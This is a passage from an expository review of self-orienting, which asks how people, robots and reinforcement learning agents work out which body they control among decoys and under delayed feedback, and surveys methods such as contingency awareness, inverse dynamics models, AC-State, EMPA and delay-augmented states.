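Fixed levels can also reveal the player's square in a less obvious way. For example, a level might always start with the goal in the middle of a corridor, one square three cells to its left and another three cells to its right. The player controls one square, and the other moves left or right at random. The policy always moves right first. If both squares are then two cells from the goal, the player's must be the left one, because the right one has moved left. If both are four cells away, the player's must be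 the right one. One of these two outcomes occurs half the time, and a network with no memory can then tell from a single picture which square to steer.

This network has used real evidence about which body it controls, but it has learnt to recognise that evidence from only one starting layout. In a new layout, the same picture may not indicate which body it controls. To test whether a network has learnt to self-orient, an experimenter should therefore vary the layouts, bodies and controls during training, then test the network on combinations it has not seen.

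Even varied training may not be enough, because trial and error can miss a strategy that depends on gathering information. *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents* reports an example from a different task, in which reinforcement learning agents chose partners for a repeated social dilemma. The agents would have earned more by choosing partners by their behaviour, but most never learned to, even though they repeatedly saw that behaviour. They tended to rely on colour instead. One reason is that the best policy is hard to discover, because it involves learning about partners as efficiently as possible.

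A self-finding game poses a similar problem. A key press that reveals the player's square earns no immediate reward. It leads to reward only if the network then steers that square, and the network has no basis for choosing it until it has learnt to interpret the evidence. The problem is milder when the decoys move at random and the player knows the keys, because the player then doesn't need to make any press purely as a test. When the keys are unknown, the network may also have to learn to repeat a press that led away from the goal.

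### Slow learning and fast inference

Deep reinforcement learning also works on a different timescale from a human player. A network adjusts its weights over many episodes, or complete attempts at a level, while a person works out which square she controls within a single episode. But the person has probably spent years moving cursors and playing games, so comparing the network's thousands of training episodes with the few levels she plays in a laboratory understates her practice and makes the network look too slow.

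It is better to stop the training, count the key presses the network needs on each of several new levels, and compare these counts with the human player's and the ideal observer's. If the network still needs far more presses than the ideal observer, it has not learnt to self-orient efficiently. If it needs about as many, it can self-orient within an episode as people do, even though it took much longer to acquire the skill.

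Slow learning is sometimes an advantage. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, players moved through networks of links that added or removed points. The best strategy was to accept losses early in order to reach the most valuable links later. Of 600 people, one discovered it, and four others learnt it from that person. A deep Q-learning agent, which uses a neural network to estimate the long-run reward of each action, found it after exploring for 20,000 rounds of training on 1,000 networks, which took less than five minutes. People tended to avoid routes that involved losses, so their expectations made the best strategy harder to find. In a self-finding game, people's expectations probably help them, since anyone who has used a mouse will assume that they control one thing on the screen and that it will respond consistently.

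In their survey *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) acknowledged that deep networks had equalled or beaten people in some respects at video games and board games, but argued that they still differed from human intelligence. Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the survey, were also on the team behind the self-finding games. These games make the difference between people and deep networks easy to measure, because they remove almost everything that makes a video game hard, and the player only has to work out which body is hers.

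### Later attempts

The machine results date from 2022 and concern algorithms that were already well known. The code and data are public, so others can run different agents on the same games. Ecosyste.ms' *304-self-orienting-in-human-and-machine-learning*, a catalogue entry for a 2024 software project, describes an adaptation of the original code for an algorithm called Double DQN. The entry explains how to plot the algorithm's performance but gives no scores. Double DQN uses one network to choose an action and another to estimate its value, which corrects deep Q-learning's tendency to overestimate future rewards. This can make training more reliable, but it does not give the agent more memory.

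Language models have since done better on a related game. According to *Evaluating Self-Orienting in Language and Reasoning Models*, GPT-4o self-oriented with near-optimal efficiency, though the reasoning model o4-mini did not. GPT-4o's result shows that the failure of older reinforcement learning algorithms did not reflect a general limit on machines.

A full record of the past is not always enough, either. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) compared people with five reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Both groups explored grid worlds and then took tests on what they had learnt. People did better in all three families of tasks, one of which was planning, even though they had to keep up with a fixed frame rate while the models could take as long as they liked. The models also received the complete history of their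 interactions at every step, so missing records can't explain their failures. The tasks did not ask anyone to find their own avatar, each model attempted each problem only once, and all five models have newer successors.

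## How a learning system can pick out what it controls

Reward carries little information about which body an agent controls, which partly explains why standard deep reinforcement learning did badly at the self-finding games. An agent that almost never scores has almost nothing to learn from. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a player scores nothing until she reaches a key in the first room. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2018) reports that A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged at best 13 points in this game in 100 million steps of training.

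Even an agent that is rewarded often may not need to identify the body it controls. In Freeway, the player steers a chicken across a road full of cars. Early in training, agents press "up" nearly all the time. This probably gets the chicken across now and then, and each crossing reinforces pressing "up", though the agent needs no information about where the chicken is.

An agent always has a record of the actions it has taken. Several methods train a system on this record, which grows at every step whether or not the agent scores.

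### Contingency awareness in Atari games

Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012), in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, defined the contingent region of a picture as the pixels whose colour in the next picture depends on the agent's current action. They could find this region exactly because an Atari emulator is deterministic and can save and reload a game. They saved the game, tried one action, reloaded it and tried another. Any pixel that differed between the two results was contingent. In the four-squares game, a single comparison would reveal the player's square if reloading also repeated the decoys' random moves. A normal player cannot make this comparison, because she sees only the result of the key she pressed.

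Bellemare and colleagues used these comparisons to train a simple classifier to predict whether a pixel was contingent from the colours around it. A second program tracked the centre of the contingent region from picture to picture, on the assumption that an avatar moves smoothly. The reinforcement learning agent then received each visual feature combined with the avatar's position on a 10 × 10 grid, so it could learn that a missile matters more when overhead.

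On 46 games not used in the design, this addition significantly improved scores in 17 and lowered them in 7. With a different set of visual features, it improved scores in 22 and lowered them in 6. The classifier was right about 97% of pixels, but most pixels are not contingent, so this figure overstates how well it identified the ones that are. On average, only 40% of the pixels it marked as contingent were contingent, and it found 57% of all contingent pixels. Bellemare and colleagues attribute these errors to dividing the screen into 5 × 5 blocks, which blur the avatar's outline but still show roughly where it is.

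They also built a version for games that cannot be reloaded. It learnt how likely each pixel was to change colour after each action, and marked a pixel as contingent if the predictions for two actions differed by more than a threshold. No single threshold suited every game (Space Invaders worked best with 0.1 and Beam Rider needed 10), and this version improved scores with only one of the two feature sets.

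### Predicting the action from two frames

Choi and colleagues reversed the problem. Their network receives two successive pictures and predicts which action the agent took between them, which makes it an inverse dynamics model. It divides the picture into a 9 × 9 grid. For each cell (*i*, *j*), it calculates a score for every possible action, *e*(*i*, *j*), from what the cell looks like and how it has changed. It also gives each cell an attention weight, α(*i*, *j*), and these weights add up to one. The prediction is

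P(action | two pictures) = softmax( Σ α(*i*, *j*) × *e*(*i*, *j*) ),

where softmax turns the weighted scores into probabilities. Cars in Freeway drive on whatever the agent does, so weight on a car doesn't help to predict the action, while weight on the chicken does. Training the network to predict actions therefore moves its attention to the avatar, although nobody has labelled the avatar.

The network minimises the sum of three losses:

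L = L_action + Σ L_cell + 0.001 × L_entropy.

L_action is the usual penalty for giving the true action a low probability. L_cell applies the same penalty to each cell's own scores, so every cell keeps learning while the attention is still in the wrong place. L_entropy is lower when the attention is more spread out, which discourages the network from fixing on one cell when the action has no visible effect, as when the avatar is in mid-jump and the keys do nothing. The extra losses also helped in Freeway, where the action is easy to guess wherever the network attends because the agent nearly always presses "up".

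The cell with the greatest weight serves as the avatar's estimated position. The estimate was typically one or two cells off, which is rough on a grid nine cells wide. The error rose when the agent entered a new room and soon fell again.

Choi and colleagues used this position to reward exploration. They counted how often the agent had been in the same cell, in the same kind of room and with the same number of points, and added a bonus of 1/√*n* on the *n*th visit. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth, so the agent gets a larger bonus for taking its avatar somewhere new.

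| Game | A2C alone | With the estimated position | With the true position and room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 13 | 6,635 | 6,600 |
| Freeway | 7.2 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Private Eye | 574 | 5,316 | 24,296 |
| Venture | 0 | 204 | 1,100 |

*Best average scores within 100 million steps, from Choi and colleagues.*

Knowing the avatar's position mattered more than counting. When the bonus depended only on the room and the points, the agent's average score in Montezuma's Revenge was 9. With PPO, another standard algorithm, and 500 million steps, the full method raised the score from 29 to 11,618. This was a record in 2018 for agents without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. But a different exploration bonus, random network distillation, did about as well at the same time, so locating the avatar was not the only way to get a high score.

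This network would still fail at the four-squares game, because it calculates a cell's attention weight only from the cell's appearance in the current picture. Four identical squares would get practically the same weight. An Atari avatar keeps its appearance, so the network can learn over millions of steps what to look for, and the classifier of Bellemare and colleagues relies on appearance similarly. If the control mapping were fixed, the scores *e*(*i*, *j*) could provide some evidence from movement, since they estimate which key would explain each square's latest move. But to find the right square, an agent would have to combine these estimates over several presses, as the ideal observer does, and the network has no memory for this.

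### Looking several steps ahead

A network that learns to predict one action from two successive pictures can also miss things the agent needs to know. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that moves around a ring of six positions, with one key for each direction. The network could treat opposite positions (1 and 4, 2 and 5, 3 and 6) as the same place and still identify every key press correctly. It would detect which way the agent had moved but not which side of the ring it was on.

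Their algorithm, AC-State, compares two pictures that may be many steps apart and predicts the first action the agent took between them. Suppose the ring has a third key that leaves the agent where it is. An agent that goes from position 1 to position 2 in two steps must have begun with "clockwise" or "stay". If it ends at position 5 instead, it must have begun with "anticlockwise". A network that merges positions 2 and 5 can't tell these cases apart, so it predicts the first action less accurately, and training pushes it to separate the two positions.

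This argument depends on the third key. Without it, an agent can get from 1 to 2 only in an odd number of steps and from 1 to 5 only in an even number. AC-State also receives the number of steps, which is then enough to tell positions 2 and 5 apart, so the network can go on merging them. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) lists such periodic worlds among AC-State's known failures, however far ahead it looks. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) remedies this by adding a model that predicts the next state.

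AC-State also has to leave out the decoys. Lamb and colleagues divide the state of the world into a part *s*, which the agent can affect or which affects its control, and a part *e*, which never interacts with it. An action *a* then changes the world according to

T(*s*′, *e*′ | *s*, *e*, *a*) = T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × T(*e*′ | *e*).

A wall in the agent's way belongs to *s*, and a randomly moving decoy belongs to *e*. Among representations that predict actions equally well, AC-State selects the one with the fewest distinct states, and a representation that tracked decoys would need more states. Lamb and colleagues prove that with enough data this recovers *s* and nothing else, provided that *s* has finitely many states, changes deterministically and can get from any state to any other within a bounded number of steps. The agent must also try every action, and its choices must not depend on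 *e*. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) applies the same division to learning actions from video.

In one test of AC-State, the picture showed nine small mazes, each with its own agent moving at random. Given the actions of one agent, AC-State recovered that agent's position almost perfectly from 3,000 steps and ignored the eight decoys. But that agent's maze was always in the same place in the picture, so the network could learn once where to look. In another test, a real robot arm moved at random between nine positions in front of a television and flashing lights. AC-State identified the arm's position with 99.83% accuracy. A one-step inverse model reached 86.75% and merged three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicts.

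Ivashkov and colleagues returned to single steps but trained two predictors together. The first predicts a compressed description of the next picture from the present description and the action. The second recovers the action from two successive descriptions. Trained alone, the first could succeed by giving every picture the same description, but the second could not recover the action from identical descriptions. In a world with one controlled dot and one randomly moving dot, the learnt description had two significant dimensions, enough for the controlled dot's position, and left out the random dot. When the actions could move a triangle but not rotate it, images reconstructed from the description showed a blurred blob in the right place. The system describes each picture separately, so it can ignore the random dot only if the two dots look different.

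### Correlations between two robot arms

A robot can also use ordinary statistics to look for its body. In *A correlational analysis of multiagent sensorimotor interactions*, Sánchez-Fibla, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2017) simulated two three-jointed arms facing each other, with an object between them that either could push. Both arms moved at random for an hour while the researchers recorded the movements of three points on each arm and one on the object. They then calculated the correlations between these signals.

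Points on the same arm moved together, so the system could use correlations among positions and velocities to group them into bodies. But the two arms produced very similar patterns, so these correlations would not have been enough to identify which arm the system controlled. It could identify its own arm by also correlating motor signals with velocities. For example, turning an arm's lowest joint moved all three points on that arm.

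The object's velocity also correlated with motor signals, especially those of the arm that had touched it more, so a correlation with motor signals is not enough to tell a body from something the body pushes. Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues suggest that an agent could notice that the object never moves by itself, but they did not build a procedure that uses this to label the object as separate from the body. They also argue that the memory systems of existing robot architectures could not record "who did what", because they stored sensations and actions without marking which agent had caused a change. Correlations over a whole hour also cannot show which arm caused a particular push, because they only describe how signals usually relate.

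### EMPA

EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent, reasons much more like the ideal observer. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, gave it a language for describing the rules of simple video games. The rules specify how each class of object moves, what happens when two objects touch, and how the player wins or loses. With ten classes, the language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games. EMPA uses Bayes' rule to judge which rules best explain what it has seen, and it deliberately brings objects into contact when it doesn't know what will happen. Its learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of 90 games, while Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 of them.

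These results give no evidence about self-orienting, because Tsividis and colleagues told EMPA which object was its avatar, how that avatar moved and what it could fire. The human players saw plain coloured blocks and knew only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar, so any time they spent finding their avatar counted against them.

Tsividis and colleagues write that EMPA could infer its avatar with the same method and a larger set of hypotheses. This seems plausible when the avatar has a colour of its own. EMPA already watches a new game for 15 steps before it tries to move, and anything that moves in that time is probably not its avatar. Finding the avatar among four identical squares would be harder, because EMPA assumes that all objects of one class behave alike. It would need to allow for one square responding to the keys while three others of the same class move at random.

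### Decoys in step, shared commands and late effects

A decoy can move in step with the avatar because the agent is reacting to the decoy. An agent that chases a ball will press "right" whenever the ball goes right, so the ball's movement predicts the action about as well as the avatar's does. Nothing in the losses of Choi and colleagues favours the avatar in this case, so the attention may settle on the ball. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their model. AC-State's guarantee no longer applies, since the agent's choices depend on something it cannot affect. The method of Bellemare and colleagues avoids the problem if it can reload the game and try each key from the same point, because the ball will make the same move after either one. Without reloading, its data may seldom show the ball going right after a press of "left".

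Random actions, like those of the two robot arms, solve most of this problem. An object whose movements match a long series of random key presses is almost certainly responding to them, not a decoy. EMPA avoids the problem only because it starts with its avatar already identified. If it had to infer the avatar, a decoy whose movements matched its actions would remain a candidate until the first mismatch.

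Several objects may also respond to the same command. Bellemare and colleagues count them all as contingent, including bullets the avatar has fired, but their tracker is designed for a single avatar. In Asterix, the icons for remaining lives also responded to the agent's actions and drew the tracker away. The attention network needs only one responsive object to predict the action, so it can ignore the others or switch between them. For two dots that always moved together, the model of Ivashkov and colleagues learnt a two-dimensional description, which has too few dimensions to represent two separate positions. AC-State could likewise store one position for a pair that never separates, but it would need both positions if a wall could stop one object and not the other. Motor correlations mark every responsive point as controllable, which is correct for an arm with several joints. EMPA's language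 has only one avatar class, and its rules for other objects (random movement, steady flight, chasing or fleeing) would fit a second responsive object poorly.

Delayed effects cause trouble for nearly all of these methods. Bellemare and colleagues look only at the next observation, one twelfth of a second later, so an effect that takes longer leaves the contingent region empty. The one-step inverse models must infer an action that has not yet changed the picture, so they can only predict it from the agent's habits, and the entropy loss of Choi and colleagues will tend to spread the attention out. EMPA would find its avatar in an unexpected place after many moves and would have to plan again each time.

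AC-State handles delays better, because a picture from several steps later can show the effect of the first action. But its proof assumes that each picture reveals the whole state, which is false when an earlier action has not yet taken effect. Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues report only correlations between signals at the same moment. Their approach would be the easiest to fix, by shifting the motor signals forward in time and finding the shift that gives the strongest correlation.

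## Delayed feedback and learning one's own delay

When an avatar responds late, the player has to find out which body is hers and how long its delay is. An ideal observer can do both at once by assigning a probability to every pair of body and lag. If the player knows which move each key commands and the lag could be anything from zero to three steps, the game with four squares has 4 × 4 = 16 hypotheses. To test the hypothesis that the third square is hers and responds two steps late, the observer compares each of that square's movements with the key the player pressed two steps earlier.

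Suppose the player's square moves randomly until her first command takes effect, so that she can't identify it just because it is standing still. She holds down "up", and within a few steps her square is climbing steadily. No decoy is likely to keep climbing with it, so she soon knows which square is hers. The start of the climb gives her a hint about the lag, but after that she learns nothing more about it by pressing "up", because her square would move the same way under all four lags. To measure the lag, she has to press a different key and count the steps until her square turns.

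If she alternates between "up" and "right", she can't distinguish a lag of zero from a lag of two, because both predict the same movements. If she presses keys at random, the predictions of any two lags match only a quarter of the time, so she can rule out a wrong lag as quickly as a wrong body. Once she can compare movements with presses from three steps earlier, the average number of false hypotheses left after *n* more movements is 15/4ⁿ, or about 0.23 after three and 0.06 after four. Without a delay, it is 3/4ⁿ, or about 0.05 after three. If she doesn't know the lag, she therefore needs about one extra movement, plus a wait of up to three steps.

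This procedure fails when a decoy copies her square two steps late. If her own square responds to her presses after one step, the decoy responds after three. Once she allows for those delays, both match her presses equally well, however she varies what she presses. To tell the squares apart, she needs other information, such as her usual lag or the fact that a copier can't move before the thing it copies.

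### A robot arm that learns its own delay

The robot arm that labels its coloured markers "self" or "other" learns its delay first and then uses it to find its body. To learn the delay, Stoytchev had the arm carry out 500 random commands, one about every five seconds, which took roughly 45 minutes. Each command moved some combination of the shoulder, elbow and wrist. Whenever a marker began to move, the program measured the time since the latest command and added it to a histogram with bins of 1/30 of a second, the interval between camera frames. It then discarded all bins less than half as full as the fullest one and averaged the rest. The result was about 1.03 seconds, a long delay caused by the arm's slow controller. (A more advanced robot that Gold and Scassellati had worked on took about half a second.)

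Real movements don't all start after exactly 1.03 seconds, so the program needs a tolerance. Stoytchev based it on Weber's law, which implies that errors in judging a time interval grow in proportion to the interval. He set the tolerance at 25% of the delay, within the 10% to 30% range that researchers have estimated for various animals. With a delay of 1.035 seconds, a movement counts as contingent if it starts between 0.776 and 1.294 seconds after the latest command.

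The program then calculates two indexes for each marker:

necessity = contingent movements ÷ motor commands

sufficiency = contingent movements ÷ all movements of that marker

The program labels a marker "self" if its necessity and sufficiency indexes are both above 0.75. These names follow Stoytchev's equations; his verbal definitions swap them. For example, if a marker moves on time after each of two commands but also moves twice at other moments, its necessity is 2/2 and its sufficiency is 2/4, so the program labels it "other".

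Necessity needed a correction because a marker on the shoulder stays still when a command bends only the elbow or wrist. Of the seven ways to move one or more of three joints, only four move the shoulder, so a shoulder marker's necessity comes to about 4/7, or 0.57, even if it responds perfectly. Stoytchev calculated necessity separately for each combination of joints and required a marker to exceed 0.75 for at least one of them.

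| Scene | Delay the program learnt | Markers labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The arm alone, two recordings | 1.029 s and 1.045 s | 6 of 6 |
| With a second arm moving independently | 1.029 s | 12 of 12 |
| With six fixed markers on the wall | 1.036 s | 12 of 12 |
| With a second arm copying the first 0.66 s late | 1.364 s | 12 of 12, when given a delay of 1.035 s |
| Live television picture of the arm | used the earlier estimate | 5 of 6 on the screen |

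*Results from Stoytchev's experiments. The last two columns come from separate stages, and the labelling stage always used a delay of 1.035 s.*

Stoytchev had only one robot arm, so he made the second by pasting a mirror-reversed recording of the same arm into the video. In the independent condition, the recording came from another session. The pasted arm's movements started at any point in the five seconds between commands, and the tolerance window covers about half a second, so about a tenth of them should fall inside it by chance. The sufficiency of the pasted arm's markers was between 0.10 and 0.12, while the real arm's markers scored at least 0.90. The wall markers never moved, but the arm sometimes passed in front of them and the tracking software mistook this for movement. Their sufficiency stayed below 0.19.

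The copying arm produced a second peak in the histogram, at about 1.7 seconds. The program averaged across both peaks and estimated the delay at 1.36 seconds, which is wrong for either arm. The tolerance window would then have run from 1.02 to 1.70 seconds, with one edge close to each peak, so the robot might have failed to recognise even its own arm. Yet when Stoytchev gave the program the correct delay, the copying arm was the easiest decoy to reject. No marker on it scored above 0.06 on either index, because it almost never moved at the right moment, whereas an independent arm sometimes does so by luck.

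Choosing the earlier peak would have given the right delay. Stoytchev considered this but left the program as it was, partly because animals that receive rewards after several different delays learn the average. He also argued that no independent robot would copy another for so long. That is reasonable outside a test, but an experimenter can keep the copying going for as long as she likes.

In the last experiment, a television in the robot's view showed the arm live from a second camera. At first, three of the six markers on the screen had too low a sufficiency because the arm often moved out of the picture. The least visible marker was on screen only 62% of the time. Stoytchev then ignored movements after a command if the marker had been visible in fewer than 80% of the frames while a response was due. With this change, five markers passed, but the sixth, a yellow one, reached a sufficiency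 of only 0.64 because its colour on the screen was too close to that of the wall. The robot thus labels a picture of its arm "self" on the same grounds as the arm. This is correct if "self" means whatever responds to the robot's commands, but the label wouldn't help the robot avoid a collision.

The method depends on the long pause between commands, because the program times each movement from the latest command. If the arm received a command every half-second, two newer commands would arrive before it responded to the first, and the program would measure the wrong interval. A player in the grid game acts at every step, so she faces this problem whenever the lag is longer than a step. She has to match a pattern of presses with a pattern of movements, which she can't do if her presses never vary.

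### A network trained without a delay

A much shorter delay can cause trouble if the system has not learnt to expect it. In *Contingency Perception and Agency Measure in Visuo-Motor Spiking Neural Networks*, Pitti, Mori and colleagues (2009) built a robot head with two cameras and a movable neck. A network of simulated neurons, which communicate through brief pulses or "spikes", controlled the head. Links between neurons that fired within about 20 milliseconds of each other grew stronger, and other links weakened. After the robot had looked around a laboratory for about ten minutes, the links had settled, and the network could partly predict what its cameras and motors would do next.

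Pitti and colleagues scored these predictions with an "agency index", which combines the share of predictions that came true with the share of the actual input that the network had predicted. A value of 1 would mean perfect prediction. With live pictures, the index averaged a little above 0.15. When they delayed the pictures by 300 milliseconds, the head moved erratically and the index fell below 0.1. Across delays of up to 2.5 seconds, the index declined steadily at first, then dropped sharply to about 0.05 at around 500 milliseconds.

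Stoytchev's arm recognised itself with a one-second delay, twice as long as the head's, because it had measured the delay beforehand. The head's network had learnt from undelayed pictures, and its links had stopped changing before the test. Its poor performance therefore doesn't show that half a second is too long for such systems in general, although a learning rule that links events 20 milliseconds apart may not work well for events 500 milliseconds apart.

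The agency index rose well above its normal level when the head faced a mirror, but it reached similar values when the head faced a person, so it also doesn't measure whether the head can identify itself. The head wore a conspicuous mask in front of the mirror, and good results were hard to get without it. A fall in the index shows that the network is predicting less well, but not that it has mistaken the head's movements for somebody else's.

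### How much delay people accept

People also become less sure that they caused a movement as the delay grows. David, Skoruppa and colleagues (2016), in *The Sense of Agency Is More Sensitive to Manipulations of Outcome*, gave fifteen adults a sensor glove and hid the gloved hand under a screen that showed a virtual hand in the same place. Participants tapped once with a finger and heard a click. On each trial, either the virtual hand's movement or the click was delayed by 0 to 600 milliseconds, and participants said whether the action was their own or another person's.

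Participants claimed the action as their own less often as the delay grew, and this drop was steeper when the click was late than when the virtual hand was. David and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They found the same pattern when a virtual button changed colour instead of making a click. One explanation they offer is that participants experienced the virtual hand as part of their own body, which made its delay harder to notice. People may tolerate less delay with a square on a screen, since it doesn't look like a hand.

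These participants were told to watch the timing closely and could answer only "me" or "another person". Someone who noticed that the hand was late but was sure it was hers could not report this. Kim and Yoshida (2024), in *Sense of agency at a temporally-delayed gaze-contingent display*, added a third answer, "delayed self". Their participants searched a blurred screen through a clear window that followed their gaze with a delay of 0 to 4,000 milliseconds. "Self" answers gradually declined as the delay grew, but participants rarely chose "other" unless the window was replaying recorded eye movements. We would expect this if people consider both what they control and how delayed it is, and can change their minds about the delay while still believing they control the same thing.

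How long a delay people accept depends on what the experimenter asks. People notice a lag of about 250 milliseconds between intending a movement and seeing it, but *The relationship and difference between delay detection ability and judgment of sense of agency* says this may be too short to weaken their judgement that they are in control. In *'Robot' Hand Illusion under Delayed Visual Feedback*, participants felt that a virtual hand belonged to them when it moved 90 or 190 milliseconds late. They still felt in control of it at 490 milliseconds, but at 590 they reported neither feeling. *A multi-dimensional framework for prosthetic embodiment* describes an experiment in which people could attribute a late movement to themselves or to an outside cause, and still chose themselves at delays of up to 1,100 milliseconds.

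People can also get used to a delay, as Stoytchev's robot does, but the measured shifts are small. In *Temporal recalibration in response to delayed visual feedback of active versus passive actions*, exposure to late feedback raised participants' threshold for detecting a delay by an average of 18 milliseconds. *Audiomotor Temporal Recalibration Modulates Decision Criterion of Self-Agency but Not Perceptual Sensitivity* reports that such exposure changes how readily people judge that they caused something, but not how well they can distinguish what they caused from what they didn't. The adjustment can also carry over from one sense to another. In *Recalibration of perceived agency transfers across modalities*, participants got used to a striped pattern that appeared 150 milliseconds after they pressed a button, and their judgements about tones also shifted.

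A delay has to be constant for people to learn it. In *Association of abnormal explicit sense of agency with cerebellar impairment in myoclonus-dystonia*, Tarrano, Galléa and colleagues (2024) used a game in which people moved a cursor to catch falling targets. The cursor was always 500 milliseconds late in one condition, and its delay varied at random in another. When the delay was constant, patients with myoclonus-dystonia, a movement disorder, judged their control differently from healthy volunteers. This difference was related to abnormalities in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps predict the results of movements. This suggests that people handle a constant delay partly through motor learning, though the study included only 19 patients.

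Young children have trouble with longer delays. Miyazaki and Hiraki (2006) put stickers on three-year-olds' heads and showed them video of themselves. The children removed the sticker when the video was live or one second late, but not when it was two seconds late, as Hirata, Fuwa and Myowa (2017) recount in *Chimpanzees recognize their own delayed self-image*. Suddendorf reports in *Children's Understanding of the Relation Between Delayed Video Representation and Current Reality* that four-year-olds can pass a similar test with a recording three minutes old. The sticker task requires more than finding a moving square, since a child also has to understand that the sticker in the picture is on her own head now.

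Hirata and colleagues tested five chimpanzees in a similar way, and three consistently removed stickers while watching video of themselves delayed by one, two or four seconds. They removed far fewer while watching a recording, more than a week old, of themselves with stickers. Their faces and the stickers looked much the same in both videos, so these chimpanzees probably relied on the connection between the video and what they had just done. They didn't need to learn this during the experiment, because each removed at least one sticker the first time it saw a delayed video. The other two chimpanzees had removed no stickers from their heads even in front of a mirror, so their failures are weak evidence about the effect of delay.

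### Steering a body that responds late

A player still has to steer her square after she has identified it. Reinforcement learning usually assumes the Markov property, which means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. A delay breaks this assumption. If the square responds to each key three steps late, its next movement depends on an earlier key press that the picture doesn't show. The same picture and the same new key press can therefore lead to different results.

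The standard remedy is to add the last *d* actions to the state, where *d* is the delay in steps. In the form given by *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021), the enlarged state is

*x*ₜ = (*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₂, …, *a*ₜ₋d).

At each step, the environment carries out the oldest action on the list, *a*ₜ₋d. The other actions move one place along, and the agent's new action joins the list. The probability of the next state is P(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ₋d), and *x*ₜ already contains both *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ₋d. The next enlarged state therefore depends only on the present one and the new action, so the Markov property holds again.

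The same method works when the agent's actions take effect immediately but its observations arrive late. The state in the list is then the last one the agent saw, and the actions are those whose results it hasn't seen yet. According to *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022), the agent can work out its belief about the present state from this list. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) explains that when delays occur in several places, only their total matters for the agent's decisions. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) notes that enlarging the problem to include this list preserves the best policy.

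The drawback is the number of states. With 100 ordinary states, four actions and a delay of three steps, there are 100 × 4³ = 6,400 enlarged states. Each extra step of delay multiplies the total by four, so a delay of ten steps gives more than 100 million. A neural network doesn't have to learn about each state separately, but learning a policy directly from enlarged states is still hard in practice, according to *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2025).

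The method also requires a constant delay that the agent knows. When delays are random, one observation can contain the late effects of several earlier actions, as *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (2026) points out. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) therefore adds both the recent actions and the measured delays to the state. But an agent that sends commands over a network can't know in advance how long the next one will take. A common solution is to hold every command until the longest possible delay has passed. This makes the delay constant, but the agent always reacts as slowly as in the worst case.

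Wikman and colleagues avoid this by having the agent send a table of possible actions, with a row for each arrival time. A buffer next to the robot uses the row that matches the actual delay, and continues along that row if the next message is late. The buffer later reports what happened, and the agent plans its next message assuming that delays will stay about the same for a while.

The method was tested on simulated walking and running robots, with small random errors added to their actions. Without such errors, a constant delay would in theory do no harm, because the last observed state and the actions still waiting to take effect would determine the present state exactly. With delays recorded from a library's wireless network, the method scored 8,369 on the simulated runner HalfCheetah, compared with 4,159 for the next best method. It came first in 14 of the 15 main comparisons. Its lead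 was smaller when the rival methods could assume a shorter delay than the worst case, but it still came first in 15 of 25 benchmarks.

Another approach changes only the training. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (2026) trains a critic, a network that estimates how good the agent's actions are, using information that becomes available only afterwards. The policy still receives only the late observations it will have in use, but the critic's extra information can improve learning.

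Delays can also make a system connect a movement with the wrong command. In *Mind the Execution Gap*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and updates a running memory with its previous action and each new observation. If commands arrive late, the action in the memory update may not be the one that caused the observed change. Giving the model the action the robot had actually carried out improved its predictions and control when it had also been trained with this information. Models trained on issued commands didn't consistently benefit.

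### Why coping with a delay is not self-orienting

These experiments in reinforcement learning measure how well an agent controls a body it has already been given. The simulated runner has no decoys, and the agent's observations describe the runner's own joints. The enlarged state also restores the Markov property only if the original state contains everything else needed to predict what happens next. In the game with four identical squares, a picture and the last three key presses still don't show which square the player controls.

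Finding one's body and steering it under a delay are therefore separate abilities. A policy trained on one marked square with a constant three-step delay could steer it perfectly but have no way to find an unmarked one. A player who has held down "up" until only one square kept climbing has found her body, but may overshoot the goal because she doesn't yet know how early to turn.

An experimenter can separate the ability to steer a delayed avatar from the ability to identify one's own avatar by varying whether the avatar is marked and whether its movements are delayed. An agent might do well when the avatar is marked and delayed, and when it is unmarked and responds at once, but fail when it is unmarked and delayed. Such an agent can steer a delayed avatar and identify one that responds at once, so its difficulty is probably in matching movements with earlier actions. If there were decoys,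 DreamerV3's mistake could produce this kind of failure.

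## Replayed recordings and copies running the same policy

A randomly moving decoy soon makes a move that the player did not command. Replay decoys and same-policy copies are harder to rule out because they move the way she does. A replay continues regardless of what she presses now, while a copy responds to the goal and to obstacles as she would but chooses its own moves. With either decoy, she can't identify her square by its purposeful movement or familiar style, so she has to compare each movement with the key she just pressed. This comparison is less informative than it is with a random decoy, because a decoy with her habits will often happen to make the move she commanded.

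### How often a copy makes the same move

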